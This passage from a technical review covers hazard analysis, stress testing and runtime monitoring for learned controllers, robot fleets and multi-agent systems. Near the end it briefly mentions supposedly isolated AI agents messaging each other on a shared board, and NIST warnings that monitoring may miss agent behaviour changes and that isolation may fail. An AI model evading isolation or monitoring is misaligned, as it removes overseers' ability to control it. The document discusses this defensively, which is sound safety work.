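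Their extension, DeepSTPA, adds developers and the stages of machine learning to the control structure. Choosing the reward function, which scores a system's behaviour during training, then becomes a control action that can be unsafe. In their example of an automatic emergency brake trained by reinforcement learning, one unsafe action is designing an incomplete reward function. If the warehouse planner used reinforcement learning, the equivalent would be rewarding short journeys without penalising stops at an exit. An analyst using ordinary STPA can also trace a hazard back to training, as in the warehouse scenario, but nothing in the operational diagram prompts this step, which DeepSTPA makes part of the procedure.

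DeepSTPA also analyses the neural network layer by layer. One of its unsafe control actions is a filter that covers too large an area of the image and so extracts too little information. This is less convincing, because whether a filter size is unsafe depends on the rest of the network. Some of the resulting requirements are general training advice, such as using more varied data, and a tester could not tell when the developers had done enough to meet them.

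Qi and colleagues compared DeepSTPA with an earlier STPA of an emergency braking system. They rated their own method as finding hazards "comprehensively" and ordinary STPA as finding them "partially", but they also rated DeepSTPA as more complex and more expensive. The comparison makes a reasonable case for modelling the development process, but they did not count hazards, so it does not show how many more an engineer would find with DeepSTPA.

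### Comparisons between methods

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner compared fault trees, FMEA and STPA quantitatively, with 21 students in three groups of seven. Each group applied each method to a different system: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. Most of the students had little experience of safety analysis. They received two hours of training in each method, and each group then agreed on a list of software safety requirements.

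| Method | Share of requirements | Share of requirement types | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44.3% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 32.6% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23.1% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA produced about 36% more requirements than FMEA in 23% more time. But the ground truth was every requirement that any of the three methods produced, with no independent expert list to show what all three had missed. The methods' shares in the first column add up to exactly 100%, so either no two methods produced the same requirement, which seems unlikely, or the researchers counted duplicates separately. The figures therefore measure each method's output, not the share of real hazards it found.

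The sample is also smaller than it looks, because each method had only three group sessions, one per system, so one energetic group could shift the results. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had also developed software for carrying out STPA, though they did not tell the students what they expected to find. The experiment provides some evidence that beginners produce more with STPA, but little evidence about experts.

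In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) applied both STPA and SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design) to the design of MammoBot, a two-armed research prototype. The robot supports patients who cannot hold the position a breast X-ray requires, because radiographers cannot hold them during the X-ray without being exposed to radiation. The researchers first modelled the procedure with clinicians, roboticists and patient representatives, then applied the two methods. In SHARD, analysts ask what would happen if each service were missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong in value.

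Many of the hazards involved no broken component. For example, the robot might register the patient as still and ready when the patient is tired and shifting position, or the radiographer might confirm a step too early. The team refined all 19 existing requirements and added eight. One new requirement keeps the X-ray locked until the patient's posture is stable, the arms are still, the patient has agreed and the radiographer has confirmed. This prevents premature exposure, but a patient who tires easily may have to hold the position longer.

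Stefanakos and colleagues attribute 13 of the 27 changes mainly to SHARD, seven to STPA and seven to both, so an engineer using only one of the methods would have missed many of them. But the study had no ground truth, and they acknowledge that the results come from a modelled procedure and expert assumptions rather than a working clinic, so some of the changes may prove unnecessary.

### Language models as assistants

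STPA involves filling in long tables, which language models can do quickly. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) built a free tool for this, described in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*. They tested it on real STPA models made by engineers and researchers, and report high accuracy. But accuracy measured against an existing analysis doesn't show whether a tool can find hazards that the original analysts missed.

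*Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) tested language models on extracting the elements of an STPA from a document. Recall against the ground-truth answers rose from 65.6% with one query to 92.1% with four. If each query had missed items independently, four would have found about 98.6% (1 − 0.344⁴), so the queries evidently tended to miss some of the same items. The test measures how completely a model extracts what is in a document, but the document itself may omit relevant elements, such as a fire alarm.

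*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to list unsafe control actions. To avoid missing cases, the tool creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action, and the model must either fill it or explain why it does not apply. With models from five vendors, the tool listed between 45 and 183 possible unsafe control actions per system. An engineer still has to judge which of them are real, and a longer list takes longer to check.

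Even comparing two such lists is difficult. An early version of the tool reported total disagreement between models because they gave the same controllers different names. Tetteh and colleagues replaced it with a comparison of shared words. When they compared entries by meaning instead, measured agreement on losses, hazards, unsafe actions and constraints was 43 to 61 percentage points higher. A low agreement score may therefore reflect differences in wording more than differences about safety.

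They also applied STPA to the tool itself and identified hazards including a model citing a safety standard that does not exist and a report being sent with unresolved errors. The tool now does not email a report that fails its checks unless an engineer records a reason. This is a useful precaution, but automatic checks for vague wording and missing links cannot detect when a well-written analysis covers the wrong system.

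### York's guidance for components, systems and organisations

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes how to build a safety case for a learned component. The University of York guidance has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, model learning, verification and deployment. At the end of each, engineers fill in a template for part of the safety argument.

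Much of the work is translating what the system needs into requirements that engineers can test on the component. In one example, a car must identify pedestrians at a crossing, in their correct positions, from 50 metres away. For the image-recognition model, this means that the rectangle it draws around each pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest one that fits. Similarly, engineers could require that the warehouse planner never plans a stop in the exit space.

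During the requirements stage, engineers may find what Hawkins and colleagues call emergent behaviour, meaning potential behaviour of the learned component that nobody could identify at the system level. If this behaviour may contribute to a hazard, the engineers must write safety requirements to ensure that it does not arise. The term usually means almost the reverse, which is behaviour of the whole that studying the parts does not reveal. The network's preference for the exit space is emergent in the AMLAS sense, and the blocked exit is emergent in the usual sense. An engineer could notice the preference by analysing the planner's routes, but would need to know about the exit to see why the preference matters.

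AMLAS requires engineers to feed their findings back into the hazard analysis of the whole system, but it does not replace that analysis. In the component's safety case, engineers take the system's safety requirements as correct, and they have to justify those requirements elsewhere. AMLAS focuses on components that learn from labelled examples before deployment, so it is less suited to a controller trained by reinforcement learning.

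York's companion guidance, SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments), covers the autonomous system as a whole. Engineers define the system's operating context and look for hazardous scenarios in its interactions with that environment. They then specify how it should behave to stay safe, including when it is outside the intended context. In the warehouse, they would use SACE to establish that the exit must stay clear, and AMLAS to work out what this requires of the planner.

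York's Safer Complex Systems framework extends the search for causes to organisations. McDermid and colleagues divide the framework into a task and technical layer, a management layer, and a governance layer, which includes laws and standards. In the warehouse, the technical cause is a planner that ignores robots already on their way. At the management layer, one department runs the robots and another runs the fire alarm, so nobody is responsible for connecting them. At the governance layer, the fire rules prohibit storing goods at an exit but do not cover machines that stop there for 12 seconds.

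McDermid and colleagues consider interactions between the layers a major source of complexity, and warn that the resulting failures may be impossible to control from one layer alone. A better planner would not help the next warehouse if the fire rules stayed the same. The framework also distinguishes controls that engineers apply during design from those that people apply in operation. It is less helpful for finding a particular hazard, and McDermid and colleagues present it as preliminary work rather than a complete, validated method. An analyst can combine the framework with STPA by drawing managers and regulators as controllers too.

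### Hazards outside the model

Analysts can find only hazards that involve something in their model of the system. If the model had left out the fire alarm, they would not have asked what the planner does when it sounds. Systematic tables can make such an omission harder to notice. A control structure with 12 commands gives 48 entries in Tetteh and colleagues' tool, and a language model could fill them all without mentioning a fire. McDermid and colleagues add that people set a system's boundary in a social context, so their biases influence what they leave out.

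Defenders of STPA can reply that it starts from losses rather than a list of parts. Someone who asks how people could get hurt in a warehouse will probably think of fire, even if the robot supplier's documents never mention it. The method also reveals missing connections, as it did with the alarm panel, but only once somebody has included both ends of the connection in the analysis.

FRAM has a consistency rule for the same problem. If an analyst gives a function a precondition, some other function must produce it. Evacuating the warehouse requires a clear exit, so the analyst has to ask what keeps the exit clear, and in this case nothing does. *How to Build a FRAM Model* claims that the rule ensures the analyst will define all the necessary functions. That claim is too strong, because the analyst can satisfy the rule with a placeholder, such as a function named "keep exit clear" with no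 further detail. The guide explains that placeholders mark the boundary of the analysis.

Bringing in people with different experience also helps. A patient may know how long someone can hold an uncomfortable position, and a night-shift worker may know where the pallets end up.

Comparing the results of two methods can give a rough idea of how much both have missed, much as ecologists estimate a fish population by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. In the MammoBot study, SHARD contributed to 20 changes and STPA to 14, with seven in common, so SHARD found half of what STPA found. If the two searches were independent, SHARD would also have found about half of all the changes needed, or 20 of about 40. Together the methods found 27, so both would have missed about 13. The paper records only the main source of each change, so the true overlap may be larger and the number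 missed smaller. But both methods used the same model of the procedure, and this calculation cannot count anything that the model left out. It therefore does not remove what Burton and McDermid call ontological uncertainty, where nothing in the model or the assurance process reveals a gap.

For a stronger test, researchers would choose a system that had an accident, give analysts only the design documents written before it, and see whether they found the hazard. The lockout at Croydon would be a good case for testing engineers who had never heard of it, but a poor one for testing a language model, because the model's training data may include the accident reports.

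## Testing for emergent behaviour and recovery

A hazard analysis produces scenarios, such as three robots waiting at a warehouse exit when the fire alarm sounds. Engineers then have to find out how easily each scenario arises and how well the system recovers from it. They can test components separately, simulate many units together, introduce faults on purpose, or have software search for failures.

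### Testing one component

In a component test, engineers give a learned component a set of inputs and count its errors, but the count doesn't show whether the errors came in succession. Suppose two pedestrian detectors each miss 1% of video frames, at ten frames a second. A detector whose misses are isolated loses a pedestrian for a tenth of a second at a time, while one whose misses come in runs of 30 loses a pedestrian for three seconds, in which a car at 15 m/s travels 45 metres. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) therefore suggests that safety requirements can limit successive errors as well as the average error rate. They can also require the component's confidence to match its accuracy, so that about 800 of 1,000 detections with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. A fallback that relies on the component's own uncertainty needs this match to work well.

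The measured error rate is only a proxy for the rate in operation because, as Burton argues, nobody can fully describe how often each situation occurs on the road. He concludes that testing inputs and outputs will typically not be enough on its own. These tests also leave out the other units, so the warehouse planner could pass a test on every individual route and still send three robots to the exit.

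### Simulating units that react to one another

Many driving simulators surround one automated car with scripted traffic. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an automated car avoids a scripted one. When both cars are automated but keep their starting points and destinations, they collide because each changes its path in response to the other.

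Their tool, EVITA, searches for such cases by imitating evolution. It starts with ten random scenarios, each consisting of the cars' starting positions, speeds and destinations, and the timing of any traffic lights. It runs them, combines and alters the better ones, and repeats until its time runs out. A scenario scores well if its cars often change their plans in response to their surroundings, if the changes differ from those in earlier scenarios, and if it needs few cars. In one of the two simulators, EVITA detects a change of plan by comparing a car's newly planned path with the one it planned a tenth of a second earlier.

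Cavaleri and colleagues compared EVITA with DoppelTest, which searches directly for collisions and traffic violations. They believe this approach tends to find the same problem repeatedly. They ran each experiment ten times, on six road networks and with two driving systems, and report that EVITA produced more varied interactions. This is partly expected because EVITA optimises for variety. The scenarios contained at most eight cars, so they could reveal a conflict at a junction but not a city-wide traffic jam.

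Some effects occur only above a minimum number of units. Two robots cannot block the warehouse exit, however long they run. In the earlier power-cut example, 800 cars overwhelmed ten remote operators, but 100 cars would have sent only 1,000 requests an hour to operators who could answer 1,200, so a trial of that size would have missed the problem. A company can sometimes reproduce such a problem in a small trial by reducing the shared resource in proportion. A trial with 80 cars and one operator has the same ratio as the full fleet and would develop the same kind of backlog. This works only if the company has recognised that the resource is shared and can scale it down, which it cannot do with a city's streets.

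### Injecting faults into groups of agents

Fault injection means deliberately introducing errors or outages to see how a system responds. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes a simple version for software agents. By default, the injector disrupts 20% of an agent's tool calls and allows up to three retries, which succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. A call therefore fails permanently 2.1% of the time (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), and an agent that makes 20 calls has about a 35% chance of at least one permanent failure.

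The injector fixes the odds of recovery in advance, so the test shows how an agent copes with a broken tool but not whether it retries sensibly. The faults are also independent of each other, whereas in a real outage a tool that has just failed will probably fail again, both for the same agent and for every other agent.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, disrupted the messages between agents. They ran 100 tasks with and without these faults, using three language models and three team layouts. In the sequential layout, a worker's findings pass through a verifier to the agent that makes the final decision. The flat layout adds a direct path from the worker to that agent. In the hierarchical layout, a supervisor delegates the work and judges the results. With faults, the flat teams succeeded 53.0% of the time, compared with 3.3% for sequential teams and 3.2% for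 hierarchical ones.

Much of that difference came from the set-up, because the direct path carried a copy of the findings that the injector had not touched. Nearly all the benefit appeared when the fault was in the worker's final handover. When a message went missing earlier, the layouts differed by less than 0.7 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues also found that a second path doesn't help if the same fault affects both. Hierarchical teams had coped best with faulty agents in the 2024 experiment, but here the supervisor had only one worker's report to rely on.

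Some teams recovered because they had another chance to get the information they had lost. In 110 runs of administrative tasks with one of the models, the injector removed a tool's result while the worker was still making queries. In 82 of those runs, the team later received another table of results, and it succeeded in 74 of them. It failed in all 28 runs in which it didn't receive another table.

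Among failures with complete records, 20.7% produced no immediate sign of trouble, and the share rose to 76.2% when a message arrived with part of its content missing. A shortened message may look normal, whereas a lost one can cause a timeout. However, the success rates partly reflect strict marking. One run produced the correct final answer but counted as a failure because the required evidence had not arrived.

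### Injecting blockages into a road network

*Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues, 2025) compared four learned traffic signal controllers with four simple ones on five simulated road networks, with and without blocked lanes. Each run simulated an hour of traffic, and the incident runs had two random blockages. The table gives average travel times for three of the controllers on two of the networks. In the learned controller shown, each junction learns separately. The greedy rule, one of the simple controllers, gives a green light to the traffic streams with the most approaching vehicles.

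| Network | Controller | Normal traffic | With blockages | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial grid, 16 junctions | Learned | 146 s | 192 s | 32% |
| | Greedy rule | 145 s | 161 s | 11% |
| | Fixed timings | 205 s | 214 s | 5% |
| Ingolstadt, 21 junctions | Learned | 243 s | 263 s | 8% |
| | Greedy rule | 302 s | 334 s | 11% |
| | Fixed timings | 295 s | 309 s | 5% |

How well a learned controller appears to perform depends heavily on the baseline. On the grid, the learned controller beat fixed timings even with blockages, but a one-sentence rule did much better. In Ingolstadt, the learned controller was fastest both with and without blockages. Fixed timings had the smallest percentage increase in travel time on both networks but the longest journeys on the grid, so an engineer needs to see the travel times as well as the increase.

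These figures probably overstate the learned controller's performance, because they are averages over its ten best consecutive training runs, which may have had mild blockages. In separate tests, Nguyen and colleagues found that training with incidents did not improve the controller's performance in later incidents unless it was given explicit information about them. They measured delay, so the experiment provides little evidence about collisions.

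Test results also depend on the strength of the disturbance. *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025) describes 20 simulated trials with 200 robots in formation. The fault probability was 0.1 except during a 20-second burst, when it rose to 0.35. An unprotected swarm broke down well before the burst. A swarm with the new protection lost almost no robots before the burst but had lost around half by the end of it, and never regained its earlier performance. A test at the background fault rate alone would have made the protection look almost perfect. Engineers should therefore keep increasing the disturbance in tests until the system fails.

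### Searching for the likeliest failure

Random simulation is a slow way to find failures in a system that rarely fails. A search that only tries to cause a failure can nearly always succeed, but it may do so through unlikely events, such as an oncoming car swerving into another car at the last moment. Adaptive stress testing instead looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure.

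Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used it on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. At each moment t, the search picks a disturbance xₜ, such as a turn by one of the aircraft. It tries to maximise the probability of the whole sequence, p(x₀) × p(x₁) × p(x₂) and so on, provided that the sequence ends in failure. (Each probability also depends on the state of the simulation at the time.) Adding logarithms is easier than multiplying small numbers, so the score for a run consists of:

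- the logarithm of each disturbance's probability;
- a bonus at the end if the run ends in failure;
- otherwise, a penalty equal to the closest distance between the aircraft.

Suppose one failure requires disturbances with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, and another requires 0.01, 0.9 and 0.9. The products are 0.005 and 0.0081, and the logarithms add up to −5.3 and −4.8. The search therefore ranks the second failure, which has one very unusual event, above the first, which has two fairly unusual events. The bonus for failure has to be large because, without it, an uneventful run with a score of −2 and a miss distance of 1 would total −3 and rank above both failures.

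ACAS X came as finished software that did not reveal its internal state, so the search controlled only the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. The same seed in the same situation always produces the same disturbance, which lets the search return to any situation by replaying the seeds that led there. It records the situations it has visited as a branching tree and works as follows:

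1. Start the encounter from its fixed initial state.
2. In a situation already in the tree, add a new random seed if the number tried there is below kNᵅ, where N is the number of visits. With the settings k = 0.5 and α = 0.85, this allows about 25 seeds after 100 visits.
3. Choose the seed with the highest value of Q + c√(ln N / n). Q is the average score that has followed the seed, n is the number of times the search has used it there, and c is a constant. Q favours seeds that have worked well, while the square root favours those that have had few tries.
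4. Advance the simulation one step with that seed, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the encounter reaches a situation outside the tree.
5. Add the new situation to the tree and finish the encounter with random seeds.
6. Use the score to update Q for each seed chosen from the tree. If the score is the best so far, save the whole sequence of seeds.
7. Start again, and return the best sequence after 2,000 runs.

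Lee and colleagues searched 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft and found a near mid-air collision in 18. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude after the warning, during the five seconds the simulation assumed the pilot would take to respond. The pilot, now below the other aircraft, then followed an instruction to climb. The danger came from the combination of the advice, the delay and the other aircraft's movement, even though no part of the system had failed.

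The encounters started in configurations likely to lead to a near collision, and the search was designed to cause one, so the 18% is not an accident rate. The search may also have missed failures in the other 82 encounters. After a software update, the same method can run the old and new versions of a system side by side and look for failures that occur only in the new one. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars, replaced the tree search with deep reinforcement learning, and found likelier failures more efficiently.

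The result is only as accurate as the probabilities in the simulator. Suppose each of 100 cars has a one in 1,000 chance of losing its data connection at a given moment. If the simulator treats the cars as independent, the probability that they all lose it together is 10⁻³⁰⁰, and the search will rank almost any other failure as more likely. If they all depend on one mast that has a one in 10,000 chance of failing, the true probability is at least 10⁻⁴. Engineers who want the search to find fleet-wide failures have to include the shared causes in the simulator.

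### Measuring recovery

Engineers can summarise a disruption as the amount of service lost. If Q(t) now stands for the level of service at time t, from 0 for none to 1 for full service, then

loss = ∫ (1 − Q(t)) dt

Suppose service falls suddenly to 40% and recovers in a straight line over five hours. The lost service forms a triangle 0.6 high and five hours long, with an area of ½ × 0.6 × 5 = 1.5, equivalent to losing 1.5 hours of full service. A complete outage lasting 1.5 hours produces the same total loss, but would be much worse for anyone who needed the service during that time.

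This measures availability, but an available system can still be dangerous. Suppose 800 driverless cars face a two-hour power cut, and each would meet ten junctions an hour where the traffic lights are out if it kept driving. The cars could keep driving and guess, stop in the road, or park. Suppose also that 5% of those that try to park find no space and stop in the road instead.

| Response | Service lost | Dark junctions crossed by guessing | Car-hours stopped in the road |
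|---|---|---|---|
| Keep driving and guess | 0 hours | 16,000 | 0 |
| Stop in the road | 2 hours | 0 | 1,600 |
| Park where possible | 2 hours | 0 | 80 |

Under the loss formula, guessing scores best, and parking and stopping in the road score the same. A safety measure must also count how long, or how often, people are exposed to each hazard, and multiply that by the chance of harm. Suppose, using invented rates, that one in 100,000 guessed crossings injures someone, as does one in 10,000 car-hours of obstruction. Guessing and stopping in the road would then each cause 0.16 injuries on average, and parking would cause 0.008. Real rates would be hard to obtain, but the table shows what a recovery test should record even when nobody knows them. The count should include people outside the system, such as the crowds at stations while trains wait safely at red signals.

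### How far mileage can go

Test driving exposes a system to real traffic and real people, but showing that an event is rare takes many hours of driving. If events occur independently at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT = ln 20, or about 3. After T hours without an event, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate is therefore about 3/T per hour.

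Supporting a claim of no more than 10⁻⁷ events an hour takes 30 million hours of driving without an event. A thousand vehicles driving ten hours a day would need 3,000 days, or about eight years. A single event raises the requirement to about 47 million hours, or 13 years for the same fleet. Any software update that changes how the vehicles drive weakens the case for counting the earlier hours.

In *LAST-V2X* (2026), two cars on crossing paths, both able to communicate by radio, avoided a conflict in all ten simulated runs. A system that failed 26% of the time would still have a 5% chance of succeeding ten times in a row.

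The assumption of independence fails for events that affect the whole fleet. A thousand cars driving in the same city for an hour provide only one hour of evidence about power cuts, because a power cut would affect them all. The fleet was on the road for only 30,000 hours in the eight years of driving, so the upper bound for an event that affects every car is 10⁻⁴ an hour, a thousand times higher than the bound that assumes independence. Adding cars in the same city would not lower it. Operating in more cities would lower it for local events, but not for a faulty update that reaches every city on the same day.

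### Whether the simulator is right

Simulation can supply the missing hours if it resembles the real system in the ways that matter. SUMO, the traffic simulator that Nguyen and colleagues used, normally removes any vehicle that has stood still for 300 seconds. This prevents one stuck car from ruining a study of ordinary traffic. In a simulation of the San Francisco power cut, the same rule would remove the stopped cars and clear the jam that the engineer wanted to study.

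Nguyen and colleagues turned the rule off. *Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2026) keeps it but exempts the blocking vehicles and the queue behind them. The exemption is a reasonable compromise, because with the rule off, an unrelated jam can last for the rest of the run and distort the results. But the engineer must know in advance which queues matter, and emergent jams may form elsewhere.

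Engineers validate a simulator by comparing it with measurements, ideally ones they did not use to build it. They need to check the behaviour of the group as well as single parts, such as a car's braking. In cruise control tests of 2018 cars, the measured slowdown grew by 23% per car, but the model that Gunter and colleagues had fitted to individual cars predicted about 16%. That difference might look tolerable in a test of one car, but over seven cars it made the real slowdown almost 50% larger than predicted. Engineers also need to check a simulator that reproduces normal traffic against a real disruption, because people may behave differently in one.

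Simulated people are often too orderly. In the ACAS X tests, the simulated pilots always obeyed after a fixed delay, so the search could not find an accident in which a pilot ignored the advice. It did find several accidents in which a pilot first manoeuvred against the advice and then complied, though Lee and colleagues note that pilots do not normally do this. Unrealistic simulated people can therefore hide real failures and produce very unlikely ones.

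The same problem affects simulated drivers. A controller that pushes into gaps will pass its tests if simulated drivers always give way to an automated car, but it will then meet real drivers who do not. If simulated drivers never give way, engineers may make the car so timid that it blocks junctions. Nguyen and colleagues made their drivers more realistic by modelling how each one learns of a blockage, through radio, road signs or an app, and how likely each is then to change route. But the results also depend on those assumptions. Engineers can test this by varying them, for example by halving the number of drivers who change route. If a different controller then performs best, the simulation is not enough to choose between controllers.

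Engineers can also include real vehicles in simulated tests. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) describes a platform that places physical and virtual vehicles in one shared space, so that a real car can react to simulated traffic without the risk of hitting it. This tests real brakes and communication delays, but it doesn't make the virtual drivers' behaviour more like that of human drivers.

### Statistical evidence and scenario coverage

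Some engineers trust statistics from operation more, while others prefer tests of a wide range of scenarios. Burton and McDermid distinguish statistical uncertainty, where people can attach probabilities to what might happen, from scenario uncertainty, where they can describe a plausible situation but have no statistics about it.

Driving hours help most with statistical uncertainty. They include situations in roughly their true proportions, and combinations that no test designer would think of. Scenario tests let engineers examine a power cut without waiting years for one, but it is hard to tell when they have tested enough. Cavaleri and colleagues sort collisions into 968 types by point of impact, speed and angle, which helps to show whether a search keeps finding the same kind of crash. But a tester could produce all 968 types without simulating a power cut, and the number of types doesn't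 show how often any of them happens.

Operating records and simulations work best together when they cover different parts of the question. Suppose a city's records show one large power cut every five years, and engineers simulate 300 of them without a car blocking an ambulance. The upper bound on the chance of a blocked ambulance is then about 1% per power cut, or one blocked ambulance in 500 years. Supporting the same claim from operating records alone would take about 1,500 years without a blocked ambulance.

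The saving depends on the simulator being accurate and on the 300 power cuts differing in time of day, extent and whether the phone network survives. Three hundred repeats of the same evening with different random numbers are closer to one test than to 300. The calculation also doesn't cover floods, faulty updates or events nobody has thought to simulate, so engineers still need data gathered after release.

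## Monitoring and adaptation in operation

A runtime monitor checks a system during operation and triggers an alarm or a fallback when a check fails. Most monitors check one unit at a time, so they can miss a hazard that several units create together.

### A learned controller with a simple backup

In the Simplex architecture, a monitor decides whether a learned controller or a simpler, better understood one is in charge. Engineers originally used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, used it to balance a pole on the end of a rotating arm. A small neural network normally drives the motor. The backup is a conventional formula based on four measurements: the angles of the arm and the pole, and how fast each is changing. The system works as follows:

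1. Sensors measure the two angles, and the software calculates the two speeds.
2. The neural network proposes a motor command, and the backup calculates its own.
3. Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor calculates an instability index. The index is 0 when the pole is perfectly balanced and 1 at the edge of the region from which the backup should be able to recover. The monitor also checks that the network's latest command arrived on time.
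4. If the index reaches 1 or the command is late, the monitor gives control to the backup.
5. The network regains control once the index falls below 0.1.

The index is xᵀPx, where x is the list of four measurements and P is a matrix of constants that engineers calculate in advance. The wide gap between 0.1 and 1 prevents rapid switching between the two controllers, which can itself make a system unstable. When the researchers pushed the pole hard, the network drove it towards a fall. The monitor switched to the backup, which restored the balance, and the network took over again.

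*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) notes that the backup may have to give up performance for safety. A delivery robot's backup, for example, might only be able to stop. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) also describes a milder intervention, a shield, which blocks or changes an unsafe command but leaves the learned controller in charge. The limits on the speed settings in the Tennessee traffic test worked in a similar way.

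### When the backup can guarantee safety

The safety argument holds only if the monitor detects the danger, and does so while the backup can still recover.

Zheng and colleagues point out that a monitor can check a condition only if the system gives it the relevant information. If a learned component leaves a pedestrian off its list of nearby objects, a monitor that checks the car's distance to each listed object will miss the pedestrian. In their second example, a small rover, Nesti and colleagues avoided relying on a learned component by having the monitor use distances directly from a laser scanner. But the learned controller used the same distances, so a scanner fault could mislead both. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that using different algorithms or sensors reduces such shared failures.

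The monitor must also allow for delays in detection and braking. Suppose a warehouse robot moves towards a wall at 2 m/s, and its backup controller can brake at 2 m/s². The robot needs 1 metre to stop. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and the brakes take another 0.2 seconds to act, the robot may travel 0.6 metres before it starts to slow down, so the monitor must switch to the backup at least 1.6 metres from the wall. If the learned controller accelerates at 1 m/s² during those 0.3 seconds, the robot reaches 2.3 m/s and needs nearly 2 metres in total.

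The monitor therefore has to allow for the worst command the learned controller could give before the backup takes effect. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a full guarantee for the pole would require predicting its state one step ahead. They left this prediction out because computing time was limited and their estimate of the recoverable region was already cautious. The problem never occurred in their experiments.

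In their timing measurements, the slowest of 10,000 round trips to the neural network took 3.976 milliseconds, just under the limit of 4. At one trip every 4 milliseconds, that sample covers only 40 seconds of operation. A longer run could well include a late command, which is why the monitor's check for late commands is important.

Engineers also rarely know the exact limits of what the backup can handle. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies this as a constraint on any safe switching rule. Nesti and colleagues tested their estimate of these limits by simulating states along its edge while varying the model's parameters by 5%, and the backup recovered from all of them. They caution that such sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee. A cautious estimate will also sometimes make the monitor switch to the backup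 earlier than necessary.

For a group of machines, the larger problem is defining recovery. A robot that stops at the warehouse exit has recovered by its own controller's criteria, but three robots stopped there still trap people inside. A proof about one robot's speed and distance to obstacles does not cover the width of the exit. Engineers would have to include the positions of the other robots in the state that the monitor checks.

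### Which monitors could detect an emergent hazard

Engineers can monitor a component's inputs, its confidence, the machine's physical limits, or patterns across the fleet. The table compares how each option would perform on two hazards from earlier examples.

| Monitor | What it checks | Three robots blocking an exit | A braking wave growing along a line of cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Whether the data resemble the training data | Unlikely to detect it, because each route request is ordinary | Unlikely to detect it until the traffic is unusual |
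| Confidence | Whether the model is sure of its answer | Unlikely to detect it, because the planner can be sure of each route | Unlikely to detect it, because each car can measure its gap well |
| Physical limits | Speed, distance and similar quantities | Detects it only if something measures the exit's clear width | Detects it late, when a car gets too close or brakes hard |
| Fleet patterns | What many units are doing together | Detects it by counting robots in each space | Detects it early by comparing the speeds of successive cars |

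Input and confidence monitors are still useful for detecting faults in a single component, although they can miss concept drift and confident mistakes. Nesti and colleagues suggest combining such monitors with their own but did not test them.

A fleet monitor can be much more sensitive than a monitor inside one car because it pools weak evidence from many cars. In the invented taxi fleet, 800 cars normally send about 13 requests for help a minute. If the requests are independent, more than 30 will arrive in one minute by chance about once a month. When traffic lights fail across the city, the fleet initially sends about 133 a minute, so an alarm set at 30 would sound almost at once. Each moving car would be sending only one request every six minutes, which would give a monitor inside the car very little evidence of a problem. A real threshold would have to vary with the time of day, because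 requests also rise when traffic is heavy.

Monitoring requires someone to choose what to count. A more general option is to check whether units that normally act independently have begun to act together. If cars stop independently and rarely, the variance of the number stopped at any moment is roughly equal to its average. When the variance rises well above the average, something is making them stop together. This check would not reveal every emergent hazard, but engineers do not need to have anticipated the cause.

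Groups of software agents need similar monitoring. The 1,200 agents on the OpenAI message board were supposed to be isolated, so even a few messages between them should have raised an alarm. Ordinary security tools may not be enough. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a meeting of more than 400 people in May, summarised in its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.) According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants warned that monitoring networks and accounts may miss changes in a model's behaviour, and that isolating one computer may not stop an agent that can use other tools and services.

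### Why most alarms can be false

A monitor that is right 99.9% of the time can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a system has one dangerous episode in 10,000 hours, and its monitor checks once a minute with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. Over those 600,000 checks, the monitor raises about 600 false alarms. Even if it also detects the real episode, only about 1 in 600 alarms indicates real danger.

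A published detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without the false alarm rate and the number of checks. The engineers in this example would need a false alarm rate of 1 in 600,000 to reduce false alarms to one per real episode.

For 800 cars that each drive ten hours a day, the monitor would produce 480 false alarms a day. If staff spend five minutes on each, they need 40 hours of work a day to find less than one real episode. They may reasonably start to spend only a few seconds on each alarm, and then miss a real one.

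Engineers can reduce false alarms by waiting for three alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur by chance only once in a billion sets of three checks. But the causes of false alarms often last. Low sun, for example, can interfere with a camera for several minutes. If each false alarm has a 50% chance of being followed by another, there will still be about 75 runs of three or more false alarms for each real episode. The rule also delays the response by two minutes, which is too long for a robot approaching a wall.

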